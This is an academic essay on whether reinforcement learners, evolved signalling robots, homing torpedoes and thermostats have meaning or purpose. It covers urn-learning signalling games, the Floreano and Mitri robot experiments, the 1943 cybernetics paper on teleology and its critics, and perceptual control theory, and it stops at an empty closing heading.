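Neither player needs beliefs about the other, only a memory of its own rewards. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that the players may not be aware that they are coordinating, or even that they are in a communication game.

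### Learners that settle for less

The result depends on the two states being equally likely. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that always performs act 1 succeeds 90% of the time without using the signal. Argiento and colleagues report simulations in which learners facing unequal odds sometimes end up ignoring the signal in this way.

Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues describe a similar result for evolving populations in *Some dynamics of signaling games*. In their basic model, a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than the population average. When the states are equally likely, almost every starting population arrives at a signalling system. When they are not equally likely, a range of starting populations ends up with receivers that always choose the act for the likelier state. If senders and receivers also mutate randomly at the same small rate, almost all populations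 do reach a signalling system, but for some other ratios of the two rates the uncommunicative outcome is stable.

Extra states cause a different problem. Suppose there are three states, three signals and three acts. The sender might use signal A for both state 1 and state 2, and alternate between B and C in state 3. The receiver then has to guess between two states when it gets A, while B and C are synonyms. The players succeed two-thirds of the time. They could do better by using C for state 2, but the receiver has only ever earned rewards for answering C with act 3, so a sender that tried this would usually fail. Argiento and colleagues had seen simulations approach such outcomes but left open whether learners could get stuck there. Hu and colleagues proved that they can, with positive probability, even though their success rate never falls on average as they learn.

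So reward can produce a code without anyone intending one, but it doesn't reliably produce a good one. Rational players who could discuss the code would notice the spare signal and reassign it.

### Robots that evolved to use a light

The robots in Floreano, Mitri and colleagues' *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007) were given much less in advance than the urn players, whose signals, states and acts are laid out for them. Ten robots searched for food in a simulated arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light visible from anywhere in the arena, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the paper disc beneath each one, grey for food and black for poison. Each robot had a ring that could shine blue and a camera that could see the other robots' blue light. A robot gained a point for every twentieth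 of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison.

A small neural network controlled each robot. It had ten inputs, which carried visual information and whether the robot had recently touched food or poison, and three outputs, which controlled the two tracks and the blue light. An artificial genome set the strengths of the 30 connections between them. The first genomes were random, so the first robots were not programmed to move in any particular way or to use the light as a signal. The researchers bred 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations, with mutation and recombination.

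Some colonies consisted of ten identical robots and others of unrelated ones. In some runs, the best 20% of individual robots became the parents of the next generation, and in others the parents came from the best 20% of colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times. They also ran the whole experiment with the blue lights disabled to test whether the lights made any difference.

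The lights helped in three of the four combinations. When the researchers selected whole colonies of identical robots, two opposite codes evolved. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots shone blue mainly near the food, and blue light attracted them. In the other eight they shone it near the poison, and in seven of these blue light repelled them. Colonies that signalled food scored higher on average, about 260 against 197 for those that signalled poison, probably because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds. But no colony of this kind changed codes in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed only how it signalled, or only how it responded, would have broken its existing code. The learners with the spare signal were stuck for much the same reason.

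Unrelated robots that competed as individuals, by contrast, tended to shine blue when they were far from the food. The food had room for only eight of the ten robots, so a robot that attracted others could lose its own place. In 17 of the 20 runs blue light still attracted the robots, and their colonies did worse than colonies with no lights. Floreano and colleagues call shining away from the food deceptive signalling. They suggest that the earliest robots shone at random, so the light was brightest where robots gathered, which was around the food. Following the light therefore helped robots find the food, and this made it advantageous to shine somewhere else.

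### A cue that selection dimmed

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this explanation on competing, unrelated robots. They first forced every robot to emit blue light at random, half of the time. As the robots got better at staying near food, the light became concentrated there, and after generation 9 it significantly attracted other robots. The light was a cue, since the robots emitted it at random and it revealed the food only because they had gathered there.

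To measure the information, the researchers divided a robot's view into four quadrants, ranked them by how much blue light each contained, and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quadrant, the second brightest and so on. They calculated the entropy of these proportions and expressed the reduction in uncertainty as a fraction of the maximum. The index is 0 if the brightness of the light gives no clue to the food's direction and 1 if it reveals the direction completely.

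In a second experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. The index rose to 0.12 by generation 16. It would have this value if the food lay in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. The index then fell steeply until about generation 46, as selection favoured robots that stayed dark while feeding. After generation 52, the robots were less likely to shine near food than near poison.

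The index never fell to zero, and blue light continued to attract robots weakly until the end. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. When the light is informative, other robots follow it closely, which puts a robot that shines at the food at a disadvantage. As the light becomes less informative, robots follow it less, and the disadvantage shrinks. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never shone near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there.

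Mitri and colleagues also tried a mutation rate 100 times lower for the second half of the run. The robots lit up near food a third less often, but the amount of information stayed about the same because more robots found the food, making the crowd there bigger. A robot that switches off its light is still part of the crowd. The researchers compare the robot to a small rodent on the forest floor, which can step more carefully but cannot move without making some noise.

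### Did anyone intend the signals?

In the 12 food-signalling runs, selection shaped the light near food because of its effect on other robots, which makes the light a signal. Yet a network with 30 connections and no model of its audience is unlikely to have intentions. The claim that signalling requires intention is about the sender's intention, so a defender can't support it by pointing to the researchers, who fitted the lights, chose how to score the robots, and hoped to see communication evolve. The researchers didn't choose the code either. The same procedure produced food-signalling in 12 runs and poison-signalling in eight, and under a different selection regime it produced lights that made the colonies worse at feeding.

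She could also refuse to call the lights signals, but then the claim about signalling would be only a decision about vocabulary. She would still need another word to distinguish the random blue light of the first generation from that of the five-hundredth, which the robots shone in particular places because of how others had responded to it.

A more serious objection is that the content is supplied by the modeller. "A means state 1" is our interpretation of some urns with balls in them. Skyrms's answer, as Shea and colleagues present it, is that a signal's content consists of the changes it makes to the probabilities of the different states. These changes are facts about the system, whatever we call the states. But this account has the same difficulty with error as Dretske's. It also ignores whether the signal is useful. A receiver that performed the worst act in every state would get signals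 with the same content as one that performed the best.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a signal's content depends on its history. On her view, which Shea and colleagues group with other "teleosemantic" theories, the content comes from how receivers act on the signal and from the conditions in which doing so has been useful enough to keep the practice going. A vervet's snake call means "snake" because running for the trees has been useful when there was a snake, even if most calls are false alarms. Selection can therefore supply the standard of error that, for a sticking fuel gauge, seemed to require a designer's intention. If a robot in a food-signalling colony shines its blue light at the poison, the signal is wrong, although nobody decided that blue should mean food.

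Shea and colleagues turn this idea into a definition of functional content. A signal has functional content only if the system is at an equilibrium maintained by some selection process and the receiver responds to that signal differently from at least one other. Its content is the state or states in which acting on the signal gives both sender and receiver a higher payoff than they would get if the receiver ignored all signals.

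In their example of deception, a female gets a payoff of 2 for mating with a high-quality male, 0 for mating with a low-quality one, and 1 for refusing. High-quality males always send a costly signal, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept half of those who send it. At this equilibrium, half of the signalers are of low quality. The signal rules out neither type of male, so its informational content cannot be false. But accepting benefits females only when the male is of high quality, and this benefit keeps the signal in use. Its functional content is therefore "high quality", which is false when a low-quality male sends the signal.

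Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, offers a rival solution that stays closer to information. He defines a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where senders use different signals for different states. Signals can also be false on this account, because the information a signal actually carries can fall short of this content.

The functional definition has some odd results. In another of Shea and colleagues' cases, sender and receiver have identical interests but only two signals for three equally likely states. The sender uses one signal for both state 1 and state 2, and the receiver's response earns 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The receiver could average 4 without signals, so the payoff in state 2 is no improvement, and the signal's functional content is just "state 1". The signal would then seem to be false whenever the sender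 uses it in state 2, although the two players are cooperating as well as they can. If the payoff in state 2 were 5 instead of 4, the content would become "state 1 or state 2", even though both players would behave exactly as before.

The definition also casts doubt on whether the robots' lights were deceptive. A competing robot gains nothing by attracting others to its food, so there may be no state in which both sides benefit from the light. If so, the light has no functional content and cannot be false. The robots' attraction to the light was also still declining in the last 200 generations, so the system was probably not at an equilibrium. The lights misled other robots, but perhaps without carrying a false message.

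The objection is right about fine detail. Blue light could mean "food here" or "grey paper here", because the two always went together in the arena and selection could not favour one meaning over the other. Shea and colleagues mention that William Harms, who had similar worries about how to divide the world into states, describes content using only the sender's sensory states and the payoffs. But the modeller cannot choose just any reading. Someone who took blue light to mean "food" in a poison-signalling colony would expect the robots to approach, and would see them turn away. Selection seems to fix content about as precisely as the coordination requires, and any further precision comes from the words we use to describe it.

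None of this affects the claim about meaning. A robot approaches a blue light because of the strengths of its connections, and it doesn't need to recognise any intention behind the light.

### Feedback between acts and feedback within an act

Both the urns and the robots depend on feedback that changes the rules governing later behaviour, unlike the feedback that keeps a car at a steady speed. Shea and colleagues note that the consequences of behaviour can "feed back" in this way in evolution, learning and choice. In the urn game, the rule is the mix of balls, and each success alters it. In the robot experiments, the rule is the set of connection strengths. These stay fixed during a robot's life, and selection adjusts them only between generations.

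Feedback can also guide a single act while it is going on. The speaker who repeats a sentence until her colleague understands uses feedback this way. Her rule for speaking may stay the same, but what she does next depends on whether he has understood yet.

The urn sender has nothing like this. It sends only one signal per round. Suppose the receiver breaks down permanently after a thousand successful rounds. Failures leave the urns unchanged, so the sender will keep drawing signals with the same probabilities. It won't signal more loudly, switch to B because A failed, or give up. Past successes shaped its rule, but it doesn't adjust any individual act of signalling in response to whether that act succeeds.

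The robots use feedback within the act when they drive, but not when they signal. When a robot steers toward a red light, its movement changes what it sees, and what it sees changes how it steers, twenty times a second. Its network can also respond to blue light from other robots, but no part of it compares what they do with what the signal was supposed to make them do. If a robot signals while at the food and no other robot comes, it cannot register that the signal has failed. Its descendants may signal more or less as a result, but only if the failure affected how many descendants the robot had.

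## The homing torpedo: purpose defined as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) bases a theory of purpose on the kind of feedback that the robots use for steering. The paper defends the idea of teleology, or directedness toward an end, which scientists distrusted because an end lies in the future and a future event cannot cause a present one. It redefines teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves teleologically, and so does a woman who lifts a glass to her mouth.

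The theory grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering reports in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed. But it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between the present state and an intended one, in this case the gap between the aircraft and the exploding shells. Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, had worked with Walter Cannon on how living bodies regulate themselves. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, credits the three men with the first clear link between animal behaviour and engineered control systems.

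### A tree of behaviour

The paper begins by defining "behavioristic" study, which looks only at an object's input and output. The output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and the input is any outside event that changes the object. What the object consists of and how its parts fit together belong to a separate, "functional" kind of study. Nahas (2025) explains in *Organisms as Agents* that ignoring the inside makes it possible to describe organisms and machines in the same terms, even though they differ greatly in their internal makeup. Two years after the paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input.

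The authors then sort behaviour by a series of divisions. Each row of the table divides the first branch of the row above it.

| Division | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active | Passive: an object that someone throws, a soaring bird |
| Is the behaviour directed at a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
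| Do signals from the goal modify it on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological" | Non-feedback: a frog's strike at a fly |
| Does it anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

They define a goal as a final condition in which the object has reached a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event.

Predictive behaviour comes in orders. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, which requires predicting one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's, and using a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. An animal's senses and nervous system both limit the predictions it can make. According to "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a bloodhound on a trail makes no predictions because smell indicates only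 distance. The paper also suggests that people may differ from other mammals partly in the orders of prediction they can manage.

The second division matters most here because it is supposed to separate machines that have purposes from those that merely serve them. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but Rosenblueth and colleagues say its movement does not strive toward any specific final condition. Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose but can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how a gun works. By contrast, they call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". The difference appears when we interfere. If the ship turns after the launch, the torpedo turns as well, whereas a bullet would carry on to where the ship used to be. If we set a clock back an hour, it does not speed up to correct the error.

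### The patient and the glass of water

Feedback can also go wrong. A machine steering toward a moving light may turn too far each time it corrects its course. If it is 10 degrees off and turns by 22, it ends up 12 degrees off on the other side. Each correction and error is larger than the last, until the machine misses the light. Engineers prevent this by damping the feedback.

According to Nahas, Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether there was any illness in which a patient who tries to pick up a pencil overshoots it and then oscillates uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor, and that it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The 1943 paper describes such a patient. He shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass of water from the table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the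 glass gets closer, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

This is the most persuasive part of the paper because the comparison with machines leads to a claim that physiologists can check. The authors only "venture to suggest" that the two oscillations have the same cause, and the resemblance does not prove it. But if they are right, feedback explains something about human action that intentions do not. The patient intends to drink just as anyone else does, so his intention does not explain why his hand swings.

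For the same reason, the case is awkward for the identity thesis, which says that an intention just is feedback control of the right kind. The patient's intention is intact even though the feedback loop is faulty. A defender could reply that a badly damped loop is still a loop, since the hand does move toward the mouth. This reply avoids outright refutation, but "the right kind" of loop then has to include loops that reliably fail to bring about what the person intends.

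### Interpretation or physiological fact

The paper gives two accounts of what makes behaviour purposeful. By its definition, purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Almost anything may be interpreted that way, including a river flowing to the sea. The paper admits that the definition looks too vague to be useful and turns to voluntary action for support. It says that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". When we decide to drink, we select a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and the movement follows automatically. Stimulating the motor areas of the brain activates the output pathways without activating a purpose. According to the paper, this is why such experiments had done so little to explain voluntary movement.

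The two accounts conflict if we treat both as definitions of purpose. The experimenter's electrode could happen to make someone's arm move toward a glass exactly as it would if she were thirsty. An observer may interpret both movements as directed at the glass, but by the authors' own account only one has a purpose behind it. The observer could tell them apart by putting an obstacle in the way, since she would reach around it if she were thirsty. So the input-output method can find evidence of the physiological fact, but it does not examine the processes inside her that make up that fact.

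We could reconcile the two accounts by saying that an observer discovers a purpose through interpretation, and that something in the nervous system makes the interpretation true. The torpedo's purpose would then also depend on something inside it, presumably its steering mechanism. The authors seem to want this, since they call its purpose intrinsic. But then two objects that behave the same way outwardly might differ in purpose, and we would have to open them up to find out.

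Their remarks about causes make their preferred account harder to identify. They write that purposefulness, as they define it, is quite independent of causality. *The Engineering of Purpose* nevertheless takes them to be offering a causal explanation, in which present causes have present effects and causation is circular. Nahas doubts this because circular causation is a feature of feedback, while their remark covers all purposeful behaviour, including some without feedback. He thinks they most likely meant that causes belong to the study of an object's insides and purposes to the study of its behaviour. If Nahas is right, the paper's official position is closer to the descriptive thesis, on which "purposeful" is a useful way to talk about a device, than to the claim that feedback explains what intentions explain. The hypothesis about the cerebellum, however, goes further than that position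 allows.

In the paper's example, the drinker selects a purpose, and feedback then guides the glass. The paper does not explain how the purpose is selected, so the 1943 theory covers how an intention guides action but not the commitment to a purpose. Nobody supposes that the torpedo selected its ship. Whether the goal is the torpedo's own or belongs to the crew that fired it is a further question, which arises even for a simple thermostat.

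### The frog's strike

The other tension concerns whether purpose requires feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require" negative feedback, because an object needs signals from its goal at some time in order to reach it. A few lines later they describe purposeful behaviour without feedback. A frog strikes at a fly so fast that no visual signal received after the strike begins could reach its muscles in time to change the movement. Their other example is a machine that someone has set to hit a shining object, although the machine is insensitive to light.

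Nahas suggests that the authors use "feedback" in two ways. In non-feedback behaviour a signal from the goal only starts the action, while in teleological behaviour such signals keep adjusting it. This fits the frog, which has to see the fly before it can strike. But a signal that only starts and aims a movement is not negative feedback as the authors define it, because no margin of error controls what happens next. Nahas's suggestion also does not help with the machine that cannot detect light. That machine never receives a signal from its goal, and neither does the gun, which the authors had just said was not intrinsically purposeful.

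A better repair is to look at more than one strike. If a frog misses a fly that stays where it is, it can aim again, using what it saw after the miss. Feedback is then absent within each strike but present over the series. The authors could keep the requirement if they specified the stretch of time it applies to. Like the gun, the machine that someone aimed in advance would then not count as purposeful, which seems right.

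The same difficulty affects their examples of prediction. They list throwing a stone under feedback behaviour, but feedback can guide only the thrower's arm. After the stone leaves her hand, nothing she sees can change its path. Yet she intends to hit the target, and would intend it even if this were the only stone she ever threw. Her intention therefore covers a part of the process that no feedback loop controls. Someone who identifies intentions with feedback would have to say that she intends only to move her arm, or else appeal to a loop she would use if she had another stone.

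### Taylor's objections and the car that follows a man

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed his *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor 1950), along with a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder by Taylor. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he objected to almost everything, if not everything, in their paper.

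Some of Taylor's objections concern definitions. The 1943 paper counts any change in an entity with respect to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor points out that a still object would then be behaving if other objects moved around it. He is right, but this does little to weaken the paper's classification, because a still object supplies no energy and the next division classes it as passive.

His objection to "correlation" is stronger, and it succeeds. The authors define a goal as a definite correlation with another object or event, but they never explain the word, and Taylor takes them to mean that two things stand in some mutual relationship. If that is enough, nearly every process that comes to a stop has reached a goal, including a dropped plate that ends up on the floor and a clock that runs down and stops with its hands at a definite angle at a definite moment. To exclude the clock,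 the authors have to insist that it does not *strive* toward that condition, but striving is what they were supposed to be defining. They could have answered that a purposeful object compensates for interference, which the plate and the clock do not, but they would then have had to give up their class of purposeful behaviour without feedback.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply widened the definition, although Taylor had complained that it excluded too little. Nahas notes that the reply makes room for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This is consistent, since a needle pushed aside swings back to north, but by the same reasoning a marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl would also count. Accepting such cases also removes the division that had kept Taylor's motionless object out of the purposeful class.

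Rosenblueth and Wiener's best argument is a question, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. In it, a car is following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it will make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being is driving or mechanical sense organs and controls are guiding it. If we are analysing the pursuit, it is hard to name one, because in both cases something detects where the man is and the car turns when he turns. Anyone who says that only the human-driven car is really chasing him has to explain what the other lacks. Rosenblueth and Wiener are therefore right about the analysis of pursuit.

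But they have put the purpose into the description of the case. Suppose the driver only wants to frighten the man and plans to brake at the last moment. Until she brakes, her car follows the same path as one whose driver wants to kill him. Or suppose she does want to kill him, and then hears on the telephone that he is the wrong man. She turns back, although his position has not changed. The mechanical controls would keep pursuing him unless someone had built them to respond to such news. An engineer could perhaps do that, but she would be adding something that looks much like a belief about who the man is. So the question shows that a human driver and a machine can pursue someone in the same way, but it leaves open whether purpose is anything more than pursuit.

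Rosenblueth and Wiener also criticized Taylor for never saying what he thought purpose was. In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted the point but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. He was right on both counts, since one can show that a definition is too broad without having a better one. He then explained purpose in terms of desire and belief. On this view, the man who walks to the bakery does so on purpose because he wants bread and believes walking there will get him some. Taylor credited the idea to Ducasse, whose *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* also defends teleological explanation but criticizes looser accounts for treating too many things as explanations.

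Taylor's proposal handles the two drivers easily, because they want different things, but it may not exclude machines. He uses "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. He treats desire in a similar way. If a belief need not be conscious, then perhaps it is just a state that makes someone act as if something were so. Taylor would need a further reason to deny that a machine could have such a state, so the point remains unsettled.

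Taylor also disputed the novelty of the cybernetic view, noting that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry's own definition, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, was closer to Taylor's, on which an action is purposeful if it occurs because it agrees with the agent's expectation. The general idea was therefore not new in 1943, although the conjecture about the cerebellum may have been. A short comment in the same journal, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), suggested that the exchange had overlooked the psychological side. That seems unfair to Taylor, who had ended by discussing beliefs and desires.

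### Goals that do not exist

Israel Scheffler, another critic of the cybernetic account, raised two difficulties for it in 1959. One is that people and animals pursue things that are not there. A man searches his coat for a wallet that a thief has already burned. A cat waits in front of a mousehole that no mouse lives in. The 1943 definition requires a final condition that relates the behaving object to another object or event. The man's search can have no such condition because the wallet no longer exists, and he cannot receive signals from it. Ordinary failure is less of a problem for the definition. The patient with the tremor spills his water, but his mouth is there and he can feel how far away the glass is.

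One reply is to define the goal by what would happen in better circumstances. The man is looking for his wallet because, if it were in the coat and nothing interfered, his search would end with the wallet in his hand. This works for the wallet and the mouse, but not for attempts to do something impossible. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to construct, with ruler and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle. They could not have succeeded in any circumstances, so their goal can't be defined this way. The definition also counts some outcomes as goals when they aren't. If there had been a banknote in the coat, the man would have ended up with that in his hand too, but he wasn't looking for a banknote.

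In another reply, *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* argues that past experience, rather than a future event, guides people who look for misplaced car keys or find their way downstairs in a power failure. This removes the worry about backward causation. It also explains how someone can search for a wallet that has burned, because his memory of it survives the fire. But that memory is inside the man, so an observer who considers only inputs and outputs cannot appeal to it.

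### Behaviour that fits several goals

Scheffler's other difficulty is that one piece of behaviour can fit several goals equally well. A torpedo might have a microphone on each side and steer toward the louder sound. When it hits a ship, it also reaches the ship's propellers, the source of the noise, and the spot where the ship is about to sink. Reaching any of these is a definite correlation with an object or event, so we cannot use the 1943 definition to tell which was the goal. Taylor had touched on the problem when he argued that we cannot pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Here, we call the ship the goal because we know what the crew that fired the torpedo wanted.

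A cybernetician can reply with an experiment. If the ship tows a noisy decoy on a long cable and the torpedo follows the decoy, its goal was the noise, not the ship. This is a good answer, and it doesn't rely on human purposes, but it works only for goals that we can separate. It also has a surprising result, because each such test moves the goal away from the ship and closer to the mechanism. The steering reduces the difference in loudness between the torpedo's two microphones. In an empty, silent sea, both microphones pick up nothing, so the difference is zero and the loop has no error to correct. The torpedo then meets the only standard it has, even though its target is missing. A cat at an empty mousehole is in a different position because, if it wants a mouse, silence does not satisfy it.

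### Putting the goal inside

Both difficulties suggest that the goal should be something inside the system that specifies an outcome, whether or not that outcome occurs. Later control theorists took this approach. In a mailing-list message, *Terminology of purposive behavior*, Powers (1993) argued that words such as "intention", "goal" and "want" all refer loosely to one idea, the selection of an outcome before it occurs, which control theorists call the reference signal. An example is the speed a driver sets on a cruise control.

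This solves the problem of the missing wallet. The man compares what his fingers find with an internal specification of what he is looking for. The specification exists even though the wallet doesn't, and the mismatch keeps him searching. The specification also helps with the banknote. He would put the banknote in his pocket and go on looking, which shows that it does not match the specification. An impossible goal is harder to explain, but we can at least suppose that a mathematician represents what a solution would have to be like without being able to produce one.

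It does mean giving up the method that the 1943 paper began with. A system's goal now depends on its internal organisation, and behaviour is only evidence of it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already moved in this direction when they discussed prediction. They say that a machine that pursues a moving light predictively needs both a photoelectric cell and a structure adequate for "interpreting the luminous input". A cat that runs to where the mouse will be is heading for a place with no mouse in it, and it cannot locate that place from present signals alone.

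The several-goals problem also returns as the question of what makes an internal state specify a ship and not a noise. This is a question about intentionality, like the question of what a stuck fuel gauge is wrong about, and here too the answer might lie in learning, selection or a designer. A reference signal gives us somewhere to look for the goal, but calling a voltage a "reference" doesn't make it refer to anything outside the circuit.

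This reply brings the cyberneticians much closer to Taylor. A state that specifies an outcome before it occurs plays part of the role he assigned to desire, and the predictions that guide a cat play part of the role of belief. Some philosophers have combined the two approaches. In *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, Adams and Mele defend an account of what intentions do when people act, which they say has its roots in a cybernetic theory of purposive behaviour. Powers, writing in the late 1970s, listed the 1943 paper and his own earlier work among attempts to deal with inner purposes, and said that none had settled the issue because all were qualitative.

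The reply does little to show that the torpedo has the ship as its goal. The torpedo's reference value is a difference of zero between its microphone signals, and that value would be the same if ships had never existed. A machine would be a better candidate if it stored a description of a particular ship, searched when it heard nothing, and ignored the decoy after comparing it with the description. It might well steer by negative feedback, but so does the simpler torpedo, so the feedback would not be what made it a better candidate.

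## The thermostat: what a control loop has and what it lacks

Working out what the torpedo was aiming at took an argument, but a thermostat's reference value is marked on its dial, and engineers know exactly how the device works. If feedback control is enough for having a purpose, then even a device this simple has one.

### A room that settles at 18 degrees

The simplest thermostats switch a furnace on and off. A proportional controller instead varies the heat, supplying more the further the room falls below the reference value. Let T be the temperature of the room, T0 the temperature outside and R the reference value. The loop gain, G, is the number of degrees by which the heater warms the room for each degree of shortfall. The heater then keeps the room G(R − T) degrees warmer than the air outside:

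T = T0 + G(R − T)

T appears on both sides because the temperature determines the heating and the heating determines the temperature. Solving for T gives

T = (T0 + G·R) / (1 + G)

Suppose the dial is at 20 and the gain is 9. The room settles at 180/10 = 18 degrees when it is 0 outside, and at 170/10 = 17 when it is −10. The heater warms the room by 18 degrees in the first case and by 27 in the second. If it had kept supplying only 18 degrees, the room would have dropped to 8, so the loop has reduced a 10-degree drop to 1 degree.

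The room never reaches 20 while it is colder than that outside. This controller heats only when there is a shortfall, so at 20 degrees the heater would be off and the room would start to cool. A higher gain makes the shortfall smaller. With a gain of 99, the room settles at 19.8 and 19.7. (Many real controllers also add heat for as long as a shortfall lasts, which eventually removes it.)

The formula gives a temperature at which the room could stay, but it does not show that the room will reach it. Suppose the sensor lags, so the heat at each step depends on the temperature one step earlier, and the room responds fully within a step. With a gain of 9 and 0 degrees outside, a room at 18.5 degrees would drop to 13.5 and then rise to 58.5. The same fault makes the patient's hand swing as he lifts a glass. A real room warms slowly, which damps the swings.

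The permanent shortfall fits poorly with the 1943 definition of a goal as a final condition. The temperature settles at 18 degrees on one day and 17 on another, although nobody has touched the dial, so by that definition the goal has changed. It is better to say that the goal stayed at 20 and the controller came closer to it in milder weather.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble nudged up the side of a bowl rolls back and eventually comes to rest at the bottom. Few people would say it has a goal, but the same algebra describes it and the thermostat. Near the bottom, the force pushing the marble back is roughly proportional to its distance from the centre. In a steady breeze it rests slightly off-centre, just as the room rests slightly below 20. A control diagram with the bottom of the bowl as the reference value and the steepness of the sides as the gain would correctly predict where the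 marble stops.

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that both sides in the dispute over the 1943 paper accepted its central concept, "feedback", on more or less intuitive grounds. The critics instead attacked the paper's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological". Relying on intuition is a problem because if feedback is whatever brings a system back after a disturbance, then the marble has it, and so does an unheated room, which returns to the outside temperature after someone opens the oven.

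We could use three differences to exclude systems like the marble in a bowl. We can disconnect the controller's sensor while leaving the heater and the room as they were, but the marble has no such part. We can turn the dial without altering anything else, but to change where the marble rests we have to move or reshape the bowl. The heater draws on its own fuel supply, while the marble rolls back using the energy from the nudge. These are good reasons for saying that only the controller has feedback, but they all concern how a system is built, so an observer who looks only at input and output cannot use them. Some systems are also hard to classify. In a toilet cistern, the float that senses the water level also closes the valve, and the water pressure that the valve holds back may help to move it.

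### Controlling what the sensor reads

The controller varies its own output, since the heat rose from 18 degrees to 27. Strictly speaking, it controls the reading of its sensor rather than the temperature of the room. The instructions for an electric blanket, which the computer scientist McCarthy (1983) copied into his notes, warn owners that if they put the control on a window sill in a cold draught, it will "think" the entire room is cold and make the bed too hot.

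William Powers, the control theorist who identified goals with reference signals, made this the basis of a general account of behaviour called perceptual control theory. *Living Control Systems* collects papers he published on the theory from 1960 onward. In the foreword, the psychologist Richard Marken contrasts it with the usual view in psychology, that a stimulus evokes a movement. Animals repeatedly build webs and dams in surroundings that are never quite the same, so repeating their movements exactly would produce varying results. On Powers's theory, they get a consistent result only because they vary what they do until their perceptions match an internal reference, which makes behaviour a means of controlling perception.

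The loops form a hierarchy, in which a higher loop acts by setting the reference value of a lower one. Suppose a woman in the heated room wants it to be 20 degrees, notices that it is only 18, and turns up the dial until the room reaches 20. If the controller's gain is 9, the dial will end up at 22.2 when it is 0 outside and at 23.3 when it is −10. She changes the controller's reference value with the weather while her own stays at 20, and a second controller could do her job. Marken thinks that a hierarchy like this can model everything from tensing a muscle to writing a poem. The variables near the top would have to be very abstract. Powers includes principles there and, above them, "system concepts", which are something like a person's world view.

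Powers also proposed a way to discover what a system controls. An observer picks a variable the system might control, predicts how a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes much less than predicted because of the system's own action, the system is probably controlling it. The table applies this test to the heating controller, starting each time with the room at 18 degrees and the outside at 0 degrees. In the second disturbance, a draught keeps the sensor 5 degrees colder than the room.

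| Disturbance | Variable | Expected if the heat stayed fixed | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside air falls to −10 | Room temperature | 8 | 17 |
| Draught on the sensor | Room temperature | 18 | 22.5 |
| Draught on the sensor | Sensor reading | 13 | 17.5 |

The controller controls the sensor reading, which resists both disturbances. The first disturbance alone would suggest that it controls the room temperature, but the draught leaves the room 4.5 degrees warmer, although only the controller has acted on the room.

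The test can also reveal the reference value, even though the room never reaches it. A 10-degree drop outside lowers the room by one degree, so 1 + G must be 10 and the gain 9. R must then be 20 for the room to be at 18. An observer could check this by seeing whether the heater stops when it is 20 degrees outside.

The test works on people too. Suppose a woman and a man hold opposite ends of two rubber bands knotted together, and she keeps the knot over a pencil mark on a sheet of paper. Whenever he pulls, she pulls the other way, and an onlooker might think she was mirroring his hand. But if he holds his hand still and slides the paper, she moves her hand to follow the mark, so he can work out without asking her that she is keeping the knot over it.

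The test requires the observer to know what would happen without control. The marble fails if we calculate the effect of a breeze from the shape of the bowl, because it then moves exactly as far as we expect, but it passes if we expect it to behave as it would on a flat table. So the observer has to decide in advance which forces belong to the surroundings and which to the system, which is the same question about feedback that came up when we first discussed the marble.

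### Does the thermostat believe anything?

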